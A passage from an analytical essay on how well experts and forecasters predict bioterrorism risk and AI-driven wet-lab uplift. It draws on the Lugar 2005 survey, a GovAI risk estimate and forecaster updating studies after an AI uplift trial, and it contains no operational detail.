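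GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how a trial result could be used in such an estimate. Suppose AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five top forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar medians, but with high uncertainty.

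Hong and colleagues' trial is the closest measurement of that ten-point gain. Their AI group did 1.4 points worse than the internet group, but their range extends to a gain of about 11 points. The trial therefore makes the assumption look unlikely for mid-2025 models but doesn't quite rule it out. It provides no evidence about the rest of the calculation, such as how many graduates would want to cause an epidemic.

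### The Lugar survey, twenty years on

Nobody can check a forecast for 2028 yet, but the period covered by an older set of forecasts has ended. In 2005 Richard Lugar, a US senator who worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, published a survey of 85 experts on weapons of mass destruction. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, compared the answers with what happened.

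| Event within ten years | Median estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological terrorist attack on a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

None of these events had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote, nearly two decades later. They call the experts' predictive ability poor, but the first ten years alone don't justify a verdict that harsh. If the four risks were independent, the average estimates implied about a 20 percent chance that none of the attacks would occur in a decade. A second decade at the same odds would lower that chance to about 4 percent, so nearly two decades without an attack make it much more likely that the estimates were too high. Prevention may also have reduced the risk, and Lugar ran the survey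 to encourage more of it.

The experts also disagreed widely, with estimates for a nuclear attack ranging from 0 to 100 percent. Booker and colleagues took approximate answers from the survey's charts and calculated that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast together explained only 8 percent of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the people answering.

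Some of the answers may not have been real forecasts. Answers between 50 and 59 percent were about three times as common as answers in the ranges just above and below, probably because many people wrote "50 percent" to mean that they had no idea. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15 percent over both five and ten years, which would imply that the second five years added no risk.

By 2005 these experts could have drawn on Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and the IAEA's smuggling records. The survey did not record the reasoning behind their estimates, so nobody can tell how much they relied on these cases. If it had recorded this, Booker and colleagues could have checked whether those who relied on such cases forecast better than those who went by instinct.

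After another ten years of plots and smuggling cases, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) again found that biosecurity experts disagreed widely about how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security. Boddie and colleagues wanted an estimate of this likelihood because the security risk of legitimate research can't be judged without one.

### Whether evidence brings forecasters together

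Hong and colleagues' trial let researchers observe how forecasters responded to new evidence. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
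|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

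The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

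A change of that size is sensible because the trial concerned only one route to an outbreak. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI raised beginners' success from 5 to 25 percent, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The risk would rise by that much if a third of it grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same. On that reading, they thought most of the risk came from other sources, such as people who already have the skills or laboratory accidents, which their definition of a human-caused outbreak included.

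Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters' estimates of the risk fell within a notably narrower range in the second survey. But by then the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's results. Some may have moved toward the middle because they learned something about biology. Others may have moved because they did not want to be outliers, which would not make the forecasts more accurate.

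Forecasters do not always agree after sharing their views. In an earlier forecasting tournament, participants could see one another's forecasts and try to persuade each other. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* found that biological risk experts still gave more than twice the superforecasters' estimate for the chance of a pathogen killing over 1 percent of the population. Only seven of those experts completed the final survey, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

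These studies tested how forecasters respond to trials, test scores and each other, but not to counts of plots, purchases or blocked queries. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by randomly assigning forecasters to see a record of foiled plots, the results of a laboratory trial, or nothing new, without letting any of them see the others' answers. If estimates drew closer together only in the group that saw the plots, the record would at least have changed how people reason about the risk. Finding out whether it had made them more accurate would take much longer.
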